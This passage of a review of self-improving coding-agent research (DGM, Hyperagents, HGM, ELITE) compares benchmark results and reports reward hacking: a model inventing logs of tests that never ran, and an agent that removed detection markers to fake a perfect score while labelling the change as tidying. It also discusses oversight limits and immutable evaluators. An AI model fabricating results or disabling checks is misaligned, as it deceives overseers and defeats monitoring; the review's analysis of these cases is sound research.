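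On Polyglot, the edits hardly transferred to the Claude models. A gain of 1.3 points on 225 exercises is only three exercises, though Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise. Switching models also raised the score more than the whole search did. The unedited agent solved 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best agent from 80 rounds of search solved 30.7% with o3-mini. Perhaps many of the edits made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models don't have.

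The agents also transferred between benchmarks, though unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent the DGM had developed on that benchmark. The best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. SWE-bench tasks require searching and editing across many files in a large project, and tools built for that also work on small exercises. Polyglot exercises mostly need one new file, so agents developed on them have little need for such tools.

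Another run of the DGM used only the Python exercises from Polyglot. The resulting agent did about as well in the other five languages as an agent developed on all six, so its improvements weren't specific to Python.

### Invented test logs

A programming agent normally runs tests to check whether its repair works. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it wrote a log of six passing tests, none of which had run, for a part of Django that connects to databases. The log showed a total running time of 0.001 seconds, and the model wrote that this speed was expected.

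The scaffold feeds the model's output back to it as input for the next step, so the invented log appeared among the real ones and the agent went on as if its repair had passed. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from the company that developed the system with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, gives this as an example of reward hacking. The example doesn't quite fit the definition, because the hidden tests ran outside the agent and an invented log did not raise the benchmark score. It was more likely to lower the score by letting a broken repair through.

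### A perfect score without the markers

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the DGM fix the problem. They ran the search for 150 iterations, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks with a new score from 0 to 2. An agent earned one point on a task if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second point if it also used real tools in every call to the model.

To detect made-up tool calls, the scaffold added special markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model must have been imitating a tool call. The agents' instructions prohibited changing the markers.

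Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use, which made invented tool calls easier to spot, and had then removed those calls from the output.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had not solved the problem. The second edit changed how the agent recorded tool calls and dropped the markers. The model could still invent a tool call, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the detector found nothing. This is a clear case of reward hacking. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", which sounds like ordinary tidying.

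It is hard to tell from the edit whether the model anticipated the effect on its score. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-editing. When they left it visible, the agents cheated this way more often, which suggests that the models used the code in at least some cases.

### How the record of edits exposed the cheating

The archive stores each agent's parent and the exact lines of code that changed. Agent 114 was two edits away from the first agent, so a person could check its perfect score by reading a short list of changes, where the missing markers were obvious. Sakana AI says this record helped the team catch the problem quickly, but that more work is needed to prevent attempts to cheat.

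The record of changes helps only if someone reads it, and a perfect score after two edits gives people a reason to look. They could easily have mistaken an edit that hid only a third of the fabrications for real progress. Later agents carry long chains of changes, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complicated for people to follow.

A list of code changes would not have exposed the invented Django tests either, because no code had changed. Finding them requires comparing what the model wrote with an independent record of which tools ran. In the DGM, the agent's own code produced part of that record, which let agent 114 spoil it. An outer program that the agents cannot edit could write the markers instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems include a similar part, which cannot be modified and can evaluate and halt the rest.

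### Benchmark scores and skill at self-editing

The DGM is recursive only if its agents get better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues never measure that skill directly, but assume it rises with the benchmark score.

When the first agent made every edit, the run reached 39.0%, compared with 50.0% when the agents edited themselves, and fewer of its children worked. This result, the paper's best evidence, suggests that improved agents make better editors. The run without an archive is consistent with this, since its agents edited themselves but hardly improved at coding, and they broke their children as often as the first agent did.

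Chen and colleagues explain why this isn't proof. The two runs have different editors, but after a few rounds the editors are also working on different programs, and some programs are easier to improve than others. In their example, any editor adds 0.1 to program A's score and 0.8 to program B's. If an early editor works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks far better although the two are equally skilled. The DGM experiment shows that letting the editor change was useful over a whole run, but not that a late agent would improve the same starting code more than the first agent would.

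Finding that out would require both agents to edit identical copies of one program on the same budget, as in the test of STOP's improvers, but the DGM paper doesn't include such a test.

Wang and colleagues also tested the assumption that good coding agents produce good successors. They compared each agent's own score in finished search trees with the highest score among its descendants. If the assumption held reliably, the correlation would be close to 1. For the DGM it was 0.285 on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. They conclude that a high score is a poor guide to which agent to develop further.

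The correlation is weak partly because of the shape of the tree. The first agent often has one of the lowest scores, yet every later agent descends from it, including the best, so it counts as a poor coder with high-scoring descendants. Noise in the scores lowers the correlation further, but the DGM also gives high-scoring agents more chances to have children, which should raise it. The figures are good evidence against relying on the score alone when choosing a parent, but weaker evidence about whether better coders make better edits.

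*Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports that whether an agent's current score predicts further improvement depends on the kind of task. On coding tasks, choosing by current score picked the agent that would improve further in over 55% of cases, compared with 25% for random choice. On general tasks, choosing by current score did worse than random choice.

That is roughly what one would expect from the reasoning behind the DGM, which depends on both the test and the self-editing being programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Hyperagents* and give the example of an agent that writes poetry. Getting better at poetry would not necessarily make it better at changing its own code.

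## Hyperagents, which also edit the procedure that edits them

In the DGM, agents rewrite their own tools, but the step that suggests what to rewrite stays as people wrote it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues argue that any fixed editing procedure limits a system, because the system can make only the improvements that the procedure can produce. Adding a second editor to improve the first doesn't help much, because the second editor is then the fixed part, and adding a third leads to the same problem.

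The DGM partly avoids the problem because its test tasks and its self-editing are both programming. An agent that reviews research papers has no such overlap. It might learn to spot a badly designed experiment, but that won't help it find faults in its own code.

The proposed solution is a hyperagent, a single program that contains both a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent can edit any part of the program, including itself. STOP's improver could also rewrite itself, but STOP kept only one version at a time. Zhang and colleagues store hyperagents in an archive like the DGM's and call the combined system DGM-Hyperagents, or DGM-H.

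### One editable program

The first hyperagent is deliberately crude. Its task agent sends the task to a language model in a single call and returns the reply. Its meta agent is a language model with a shell, a file editor, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase at a given location. The code around the meta agent also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but doesn't include either in the prompt.

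In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and the parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program to create a child. The system then tests the child's task agent and adds the child to the archive if it runs. If the edit changed the meta agent, the new version does the editing when that child becomes a parent.

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and number of model calls. In the main experiments, it can't change the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. That rule is nearly the same as the DGM's. The main difference is that it compares each agent's score with the average of the three best scores so far instead of with a fixed 50%, so it still distinguishes between good agents when most of them score well above 50%.

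### Results on four kinds of task

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report the median. On the Polyglot programming exercises, they used the same models and number of rounds as in the DGM experiment. The score on the 50 training exercises rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, compared with 38.0% for the DGM. On the full benchmark it rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with 30.7% for the DGM. The more general system did slightly worse than the DGM, but it didn't need a diagnosis step written for programming. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports that the published set-up accidentally left the answers to these exercises where the agents could access them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this, but it is unknown whether the models in their experiments used the answers.

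The next experiment combined two tasks in one run of 100 rounds, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet making the edits. In the first task, GPT-4o reads a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In the second, Claude writes a reward function, a formula that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, and a training algorithm uses the formula to teach the robot. During the search, the robot has to learn to walk forward. In the final test, Claude has to write a different reward function, one that gets the robot's torso as high as possible.

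The table shows scores on test tasks that the agents had not seen, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 71% (59–75) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with the first meta agent making every edit | 0% (0–13) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0% (0–56) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0% (0–51) | 0 (0–0.090) |
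| DGM customised by hand for these tasks | 59% (57–65) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-designed solution | 63% | 0.348 |

The rise from 0% to 71% overstates how much better the system became at judging papers. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to answer "accept" or "reject" correctly formatted. A later agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so it is fairer to describe the improvement as a still considerable gain from about 50% to 71%.

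The change in approach is clearer in the robot results. The human-designed reward function rewards height, which teaches the robot to stand still and stretch. To get higher, the robot has to crouch and then jump, so the reward function must encourage movements that lower the torso at first. DGM-H's reward functions almost always produced jumping, while those from the customised DGM often left the robot standing.

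Many of the edits behind these gains changed the task agent's instructions. An early version of the paper reviewer told the model to be rigorous and critical, which proved unreliable. A later version had it list a paper's weaknesses under set headings and then apply a rule, such as rejecting any paper with two significant weaknesses. In the robot task, the model kept using variables that didn't exist in the simulator, so the meta agent added a list of the available variables.

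Zhang and colleagues conclude that DGM-H needs both an editable meta agent and an archive, because it beat both weakened versions by a statistically significant margin on both tasks. But the fixed meta agent in this comparison was the crude first one, with its one-sentence prompt. It stands in for Meta Agent Search, whose fixed editor had much fuller instructions and reviewed each design twice. The customised DGM, which has a fixed procedure that people wrote for these tasks, did nearly as well as DGM-H, and the difference was not statistically significant. So an editable procedure can start out crude and end up roughly as good as a handmade one, but the experiment doesn't show that it is better.

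### Measuring improvement at improving

A higher task score doesn't reveal whether the meta agent has become a better editor. To measure this separately, Zhang and colleagues give a meta agent M a starting task agent A and let it produce k new task agents, using a search procedure G. M itself stays fixed throughout. They define "improvement at k" as

imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max S(A′, T) − S(A, T)

where S is the score on a set of tasks T and the maximum runs over the k new agents A′. If the starting agent scores 20% and the best of 50 new ones scores 55%, imp@50 is 0.35. In practice, the researchers choose the best agent on one set of problems and measure its gain on another, which makes it less likely that a lucky score inflates the result.

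They used this measure to test whether skill at editing carries over to a new kind of task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The task agent receives a problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a candidate's attempt, and must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. It is scored by how often its grade matches the one human experts gave. No hyperagent had worked on this task during the earlier runs.

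From each of the five runs on papers and robots, the researchers took one hyperagent. They wanted one whose descendants had improved quickly, even if its own score was unremarkable, so they ranked the candidates by

growth(i) = average of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6ᵈ over all descendants j

where α is an agent's score and d is the number of edits between i and j. A gain of 0.10 after one edit counts as 0.06, but after three edits it counts as only about 0.02, because an agent deserves less credit for improvements that came long after it. Only agents with at least three descendants were eligible.

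Carrying over the whole hyperagent would not show which half produced any benefit, so the researchers also reset one half to its original state and kept the other as edited. In every case, the starting meta agent then made 50 edits without changing itself.

| Part carried over | Median imp@50 | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
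| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Every run with an evolved meta agent gained at least 0.54, and only one run without one came close. Agents from the customised DGM did not help on the new task (their median imp@50 was zero), so that system's earlier gains seem to have depended on the instructions people had written for the earlier tasks.

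This is much more direct evidence than the DGM experiments provided. Only the meta agent is carried over, so the old and new editors start from the same task agent, and they make the same number of edits. This is close to the test that Chen and colleagues recommend for claims of a better improver. The evidence also shows the editor working on a task it was not developed for.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. As in paper review, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guessing among the four grades would score 25%, so much of the 0.62 could come from fixing the format. The first meta agent usually failed to fix it in 50 attempts, perhaps because its prompt had no instruction to look at the test results. The budgets were also equal only in the number of rounds, and an evolved meta agent can make more model calls per round, within a time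 limit. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with equal computation to future work.

### Memory and performance tracking

The evolved meta agents had gained tools that nobody had asked for. One of the first changes was to read the earlier test results and put a summary of successes and errors into the meta agent's prompt. Another was a performance tracker, which saves each version's score to a file and works out whether recent versions are better than the ones before. The core of it, in simplified form, is:

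```python
recent = average(scores[-5:])
older = average(scores[-10:-5])
trend = recent - older
```

The meta agents also built a persistent memory, a file of notes that later versions can read. In one run, version 55 of the paper reviewer was right 63% of the time but accepted only 25% of papers. Version 64 was slightly less accurate, at 61%, but more balanced. In its notes, the meta agent recommended combining version 55's critical reasoning with version 64's balance. Version 66 then accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. In the next note, the meta agent attributed this to an overcorrection and set out clearer grounds for rejection.

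Another addition checks whether one answer dominates, as it did in the agent that accepted 99% of papers. After the meta agent received a warning about this imbalance, predictions became more balanced and accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. Some meta agents also began to plan around the number of rounds left, suggesting large changes when more than five remained and only safe fixes in the last two.

From reading the code, Zhang and colleagues credit such tools for the transfer to mathematics grading. That makes sense, since a record of past edits is useful for any task, unlike a checklist for reviewing papers. But the experiment only tested the meta agent separately from the task agent. It didn't test the memory, the tracker and the improved prompt separately, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Most of the improvement may have come from showing the model its test results.

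### Whether the gains build on each other

Improvement compounds only if better editors produce still better editors. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by letting the transferred hyperagents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. The hyperagents reached 64%, compared with 61% for runs that started from the crude first agent, but the difference is not statistically significant.

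The transferred agents therefore had a head start, but the others had nearly caught up by the end. The transferred meta agents had reached 63% in 50 rounds without changing themselves. When they could edit themselves and had four times as many rounds, the median was only one point higher. The researchers note that gains become harder to make as scores rise, and they see the result as support for the possibility that improvements compound. The support is weak, because a useful set of editing tools that transfers once would produce much the same result.

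The system also improved ProofAutoGrader, a well-designed grader that people had already made for this benchmark. Starting from that grader and a transferred meta agent, it raised the test score from 67% to 70%. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, though that set includes problems used during the search. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions and slightly worse at recognising fully correct ones.

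*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested hyperagents independently on six games. On new levels of the same difficulty, the improved agent beat the original in five games. On harder levels it also won in five, though not the same five. When moved to another game that required the same main skill, the improved agent beat the original in only two of six cases.

None of the 345 changes that the hyperagents kept in these games altered the improver, according to a language model that classified them. The agents had permission to edit it but changed only the part that played the games. Xu and colleagues then built versions for one of the games, a combat game, that explicitly allowed the improver to change itself, and 20% to 45% of the changes these versions kept were to the improver. One version scored 1.326 with an editable improver and 1.207 with a fixed one. The ordinary hyperagent,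 which had left its improver alone, scored 1.433, but it started from a different scaffold, so the comparison is loose. Still, these results show that a system may not edit its improver even when it can, and may not need to in order to score well.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The experiments used a limited set of tasks, models whose weights never changed, and fixed rules for testing. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The researchers suggest that generating new tasks as the agents improve might keep progress going.

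### Editable parent selection and the safety discussion

In a preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents. The initial rule picked parents at random, and each round used the rule from the newest agent in the archive. The average test score on paper review and robot reward design was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the handmade rule from the main experiments. The differences were not statistically significant, so the trial shows only that editing the rule is feasible.

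In every run, the meta agent soon replaced random choice with a version of a well-known method called upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each agent's score,

bonus = c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the total number of children in the archive, n is the number this agent has produced, and c sets how much exploration counts. An agent with few children gets a larger bonus, much as in the DGM's own rule. Later versions added further bonuses, for example for recent agents, and increased exploration when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues think this extra complexity may explain why the edited rules did not beat the simpler handmade one.

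For safety, all the code ran in containers with no general internet access and limits on time and memory. People oversaw the experiments, and the published logs include every code change and failure. The agents could not access the final test tasks, but this did not stop an agent from finding ways to raise its training score without getting better at the task. A system that predicts conference decisions can learn the reviewers' biases along with their standards, and apply them more consistently than people would.

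The researchers also worry more broadly that such systems could change faster than people can check them, and they warn that the present safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as the systems grow more capable. An editable meta agent makes checking harder because a reviewer has to consider how a change will affect later edits as well as what it does now. For example, a note in the memory file could influence the next ten versions without changing how the current one performs.

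Zhang and colleagues propose letting future hyperagents modify the evaluation process as well as parent selection. This would remove another limit on what the system can improve, but it would also make reward hacking easier, which is partly why they kept the evaluation fixed in their experiments.

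## Huxley-Gödel Machine and ELITE, two ways to choose which edits to keep

The DGM and the hyperagents use benchmark scores to choose which agents to develop further, but these scores are expensive to obtain and only a rough guide to how good an agent's descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by the results of the agent and its descendants, and ELITE chooses edits without any task scores.

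### The cost of testing

Testing an agent usually costs far more than editing it. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) measured both costs on the Polyglot programming exercises. One edit cost $0.12, while testing the edited agent on 50 exercises cost $6.00 and took 2.6 hours of processor time. At those prices, a search that makes 80 agents would cost about $10 for edits and $480 for tests.

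Smaller tests cost less to run but give noisier scores. In a search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Fu and colleagues scored each agent on 50 of the tasks. The starting agent solved 14, and the highest-scoring later agent solved 19. When they ran both agents three times on all 89 tasks, the later agent solved an average of 25 tasks and the starting agent solved an average of 26.

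### Clade metaproductivity

Wang and colleagues named HGM after the biologist Julian Huxley, from whom they took the idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. Primates, for example, form a clade. In a search tree, an agent's clade consists of the agent, its children, their children and so on.

Clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the score we can expect from the best agent in a clade once the search is over:

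CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over all agents a′ in a's clade at the end of the search

U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E averages over all the ways the rest of the search could go. (The full definition uses the agent the search would pick as its final answer, which is the best one if the search picks correctly.) An agent with a mediocre U can have a high CMP if its edits lead to good agents later.

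The true CMP depends on agents that don't exist yet, so HGM estimates it from the ones that do. It pools all the test results in the clade:

estimate(a) = tasks passed in a's clade / tasks attempted in a's clade

Suppose agents A and B are children of the same first agent. Each has two children of its own, and every agent has attempted ten tasks.

| Agent | Own result | Result of its clade |
|---|---|---|
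| A | 7 of 10 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| A1, child of A | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| A2, child of A | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| B | 4 of 10 | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| B1, child of B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| B2, child of B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 (50%) |

A system that always builds on the best scorer, as SICA does, would edit A again. But both of A's children scored much worse than A, while both of B's scored better than B. Perhaps A gained a feature that solves a few more tasks but makes its code hard to edit, or perhaps it was just lucky on its ten tasks. Either way, A is the wrong parent. HGM would most likely edit B1 next. Until B1 has children, its estimate is its own score.

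The DGM's rule would lower A's weight because A already has two children. But the reduction depends only on how many working children an agent has, not how well they did, so A would still have more than three times B's weight.

### Editing or testing

HGM doesn't always edit the agent with the highest estimate, since an agent with few results may be better than it looks. It uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from

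Beta(τ(1 + passed), τ(1 + failed))

and edits the agent with the highest draw. The Beta distribution covers the success rates that fit the clade's results, and it narrows as results accumulate. An agent with few results therefore has a wide range and sometimes wins. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains of it. It starts at 1 and reaches 2 when half the budget is gone, which narrows all the ranges and concentrates the search on the strongest clades.

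SICA and the DGM immediately test each new agent on a batch of tasks, even if it fails the first several. HGM treats testing as a separate decision and assigns one task at a time. It chooses which agent to test with the same random draw, but bases the draw on the agent's own results instead of its clade's. Strong agents therefore get most of the tests, which pulls each clade's pooled result towards its best members.

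HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. It can have about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

Fu and colleagues object that because agents end up attempting different tasks, an agent can score well by drawing easy ones. Wang and colleagues noticed a related bias when many tests run in parallel. The easy tasks usually finish first, so a new agent's first results tend to be successes. They found that this bias had almost disappeared once an agent had more than 50 results. But 800 tests spread over 55 agents average fewer than 15 each, so many agents in a typical search never reach 50.

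### The link to the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only after proving that it helps. Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, prove that under certain assumptions a system that knew the true CMP of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The main assumptions are:

- Only the score of the final agent matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it attempts the task or what happened before.
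- Searching for proofs uses up none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses up exactly one unit of the budget.

In the proof's setting, the machine holds a parent and its new child at each step. It keeps one as the next parent and can never return to the one it rejects. Every agent it can still reach therefore belongs to the kept agent's clade, so the expected final score after keeping an agent is that agent's CMP. The machine can therefore choose optimally by comparing the CMPs of the parent and child.

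The theorem is a good reason to care about descendants, but it doesn't guarantee that HGM chooses well. HGM only estimates CMP, by averaging the results of existing agents, whereas CMP itself concerns the best agent at the end of the search. The theorem doesn't limit how far the estimate can be from the true value. The third assumption also removes the main practical obstacle to building a Gödel machine, the computation needed to find proofs.

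### HGM's correlations and scores

Wang and colleagues found the weak correlations for the DGM when they compared how well each system's guide predicts the score of an agent's best descendant. HGM's estimate would have had an unfair advantage if it included that score, so they calculated it only from the agent's other branches, leaving out the agent's own results and the whole branch that contained its best descendant.

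| System and its guide | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| DGM, agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| HGM, clade's pooled results | 0.778 | 0.626 |

These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, HGM's correlation is 0.512 on SWE-bench Verified, not far above SICA's 0.444, and 0.873 on Polyglot.

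SICA and the DGM use the same guide in this comparison, but their correlations differ because each system built its own search tree. Some of HGM's lead could also come from its tree. The estimate doesn't help with an agent that has no children yet, because HGM then has only the agent's own score.

The DGM rerun with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini was also part of a comparison in which all three systems started from the same agent and were limited to 800 tests. For Polyglot, two sizes of the open model Qwen3-Coder made the edits and solved the tasks.

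| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench Verified, HGM's best agent solved 34 tasks and the DGM's solved 32, a difference that could easily be luck. SICA got stuck after 360 tests because its prompts had outgrown the model's context window. HGM's time saving over the DGM is more convincing than its lead in tasks solved. Both ran the same number of tests, so most of the saving probably came from editing and testing in parallel, which leaves fewer processors idle.

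In a larger run, HGM used 8,000 tests on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent then solved 40.1% of 207 problems it had not evolved on, taken from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite, while the starting agent solved 34.8%. The human-designed SWE-agent solved 39.6% with the same model, one problem fewer than HGM's agent. Wang and colleagues describe HGM's result as human-level design.

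Some of the edits changed how the agents edit themselves. One agent rewrote its procedure so that a single instruction triggered several self-modifications in a row. Many agents also saved their changes in patch files, which list the lines added and removed. Later patches recorded changes to earlier patches, and the researchers found these nested patches "mind-bending" to read.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps HGM's search but gives the editor more attempts to work from. HGM bases each edit on one failed attempt. The newer system can also show the editor one agent's attempts at two tasks, which may reveal a recurring fault, or two agents' attempts at the same task, so that one can learn from the other. With 200 tests each, the newer system scored 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and HGM scored 73.3%, a difference of three tasks. On Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 50.8%, the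 newer system reached 93.2% and HGM 77.9%. The Polyglot agents then attempted problems from SWE-bench Pro. The newer system's agent solved 26.7%, the starting agent 16.7% and HGM's agent 13.3%. But the experiments included few repeated runs. Without the comparison between agents, the newer system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below plain HGM, which suggests that single runs vary by several points.

### From seven proposals to one new agent

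In November 2026, Ren and colleagues published ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate. They reason that an edit to a coding agent is itself a program, so a model can read it and judge whether to keep it without running the agent on any tasks. In simplified form, the loop is:

```python
for generation in range(10):
    ideas = propose(agent.code, history, count=7)
    children = [agent.edit(copy(agent.code), idea) for idea in ideas]
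    valid = [child for child in children if basic_check(child)]
    if valid:
        combined = integrate(agent.code, valid)
        if stricter_check(combined):
            agent = combined
```

The model reads the agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. Each proposal must name a limitation in the current code, a mechanism to fix it, and the conditions under which the fix is complete. The prompt prohibits using benchmark task IDs, hidden tests or known solutions.

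The agent then implements each of the seven proposals in its own fresh copy of the same parent, so that no change depends on another. This makes it easier to compare the changes and to take one without the rest.

Each child must pass a validity check run by an ordinary script, without a language model. The script confirms that the child contains a change, the code compiles, the modules and tools load, and the edit touched only permitted files. It also applies rules about new dependencies.

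At the integration step, the model reads a summary of every valid child, shortlists one to three of them and reads their changes in full. It looks for mechanisms that work together and rejects those that are redundant, conflicting, incomplete or needlessly complicated. It then reimplements the chosen mechanisms in the parent's code instead of merging the patches line by line.

One integration improved the tool that runs shell commands. The parent's version timed out on very long output and didn't report a command's exit code, the number that shows whether the command succeeded. One child fixed only the exit code, and another fixed only the timeouts and could read 100,000 lines of output. The integrated version included both fixes.

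In another case, a child had changed the file editor to replace text that only roughly matched the request. When asked to replace `timeout_s`, which wasn't in the file, the editor replaced `timeout_ms` instead. The integrated version still allowed inexact matches, but only when the difference was in spaces at the ends of lines.

The combined agent must pass a stricter check before it becomes the next parent. Scripts run it through a few prepared scenarios to confirm that every tool call gets a reply, that messages come in the right order, and that the agent stops within set limits. If it fails, ELITE keeps the old parent and tries again in the next generation.

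In one run that the paper describes in detail, five of the ten generations produced an accepted agent. Three failed before integration because the model did not produce a usable set of proposals, and the stricter check rejected two combined agents.

### The comparison on SWE-bench Pro

Ren and colleagues compared the three systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent. They ran each system three times. The DGM and HGM used results on these tasks to guide their searches, while ELITE's agents attempted them only after the search had ended.

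| System | Average score | Tasks solved, of 60 | Hours of evolution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 36 | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 52 | 43.15 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 53 | 15.66 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 51.3 | 4.90 | $8 |

ELITE finished less than one task behind the DGM and fewer than two behind HGM. Individual runs of the same system differed by up to two tasks, so chance alone could produce gaps of about this size. ELITE's evolution was 8.8 times faster than the DGM's and 3.2 times faster than HGM's. The exact ratios depend on how many processes each system ran at once, but ELITE does avoid about 800 tests per search. Cheaper models have also lowered the cost of testing; the original DGM run cost about $22,000.

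With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind. Its score rose from 33.3% to 45.6%, while HGM reached 48.3% and the DGM 50.0%, nearly three tasks more than ELITE. HGM and the DGM had only one run each with this model.

Five of the eight people who wrote the ELITE paper, including Schmidhuber, also worked on HGM, the earlier system that is ELITE's strongest competitor. They had good reason to run HGM properly, but no outside team has yet repeated the comparison.

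Most of ELITE's gain came from its first accepted update. In the run that the paper follows in detail, that update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, a gain of 13 tasks. The next four updates added three more tasks, bringing the final score to 86.7%. Six of the seven children at the first step scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own. Six different edits had each added at least ten tasks, so the starting agent probably had faults that were easy to find. Like the DGM's first agent, it could change a file only by rewriting the whole file.

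ELITE also improved a better-designed starting agent. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, it raised the score of mini-swe-agent, the small scaffold that Live-SWE-agent also started with, from 71.7% to 83.3% on the same 60 tasks. This gain of seven tasks comes from a single run.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

The DGM and HGM had an advantage in this comparison because they selected agents by their results on the same 60 tasks that produced their final scores. This practice is common in research on self-editing scaffolds. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that it breaks the usual separation between training and test data and can make a scaffold, or harness, look more useful than it is.

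Scores on other benchmarks are therefore more informative. Ren and colleagues tested the finished agents, without further edits, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The DGM and HGM gained 16 or 17 tasks on SWE-bench Pro but almost none here. ELITE gained between four and five tasks on SWE-bench Verified and between two and three on Polyglot. It also transferred best with Qwen-3.7-Plus.

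The obvious explanation is that repeated selection on the same 60 tasks favours edits that suit those tasks. A variant of ELITE gives this some support. In each generation, it tested all seven children on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. It scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the highest of any version with seven children, but 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot, both below standard ELITE.

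Selection by score can't be the whole explanation, because another variant that didn't use scores also transferred worse than the full system, scoring 68.0% and 64.0%. In that variant, a language model picked one child by reading the code. Combining several children may therefore matter as much as ignoring the scores. Each of these variants had only one run.

### ELITE without its validity checks

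When Ren and colleagues removed both validity checks, the average score over three runs after ten generations of edits fell to 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, about the same as the starting agent's. It fell to 51.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot, below the starting agent's 64.0% on each.

Like STOP, ELITE has only one line of descent, so if a broken agent passes the checks, every later agent descends from it. ELITE has no score that would reveal the damage, so the checks are its only protection against an edit that looks sensible but doesn't work.

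The experiment removed both checks together, so it doesn't separate their effects. In the run the paper follows in detail, the first check rejected seven of 48 children, but six were false alarms from an overly cautious rule, and the seventh had edited a file outside the permitted area. The stricter check rejected two of seven combined agents, one for putting tool messages in the wrong order and one for exceeding the limit on calls. Those two would otherwise have become parents, so the stricter check may well account for most of the combined effect.

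### Without a score to game

A system that never receives its score seems to have no incentive to cheat on the test. Ren and colleagues didn't measure whether ELITE produces fewer cheating edits than the DGM or HGM, so what follows is an argument, not an experimental result.

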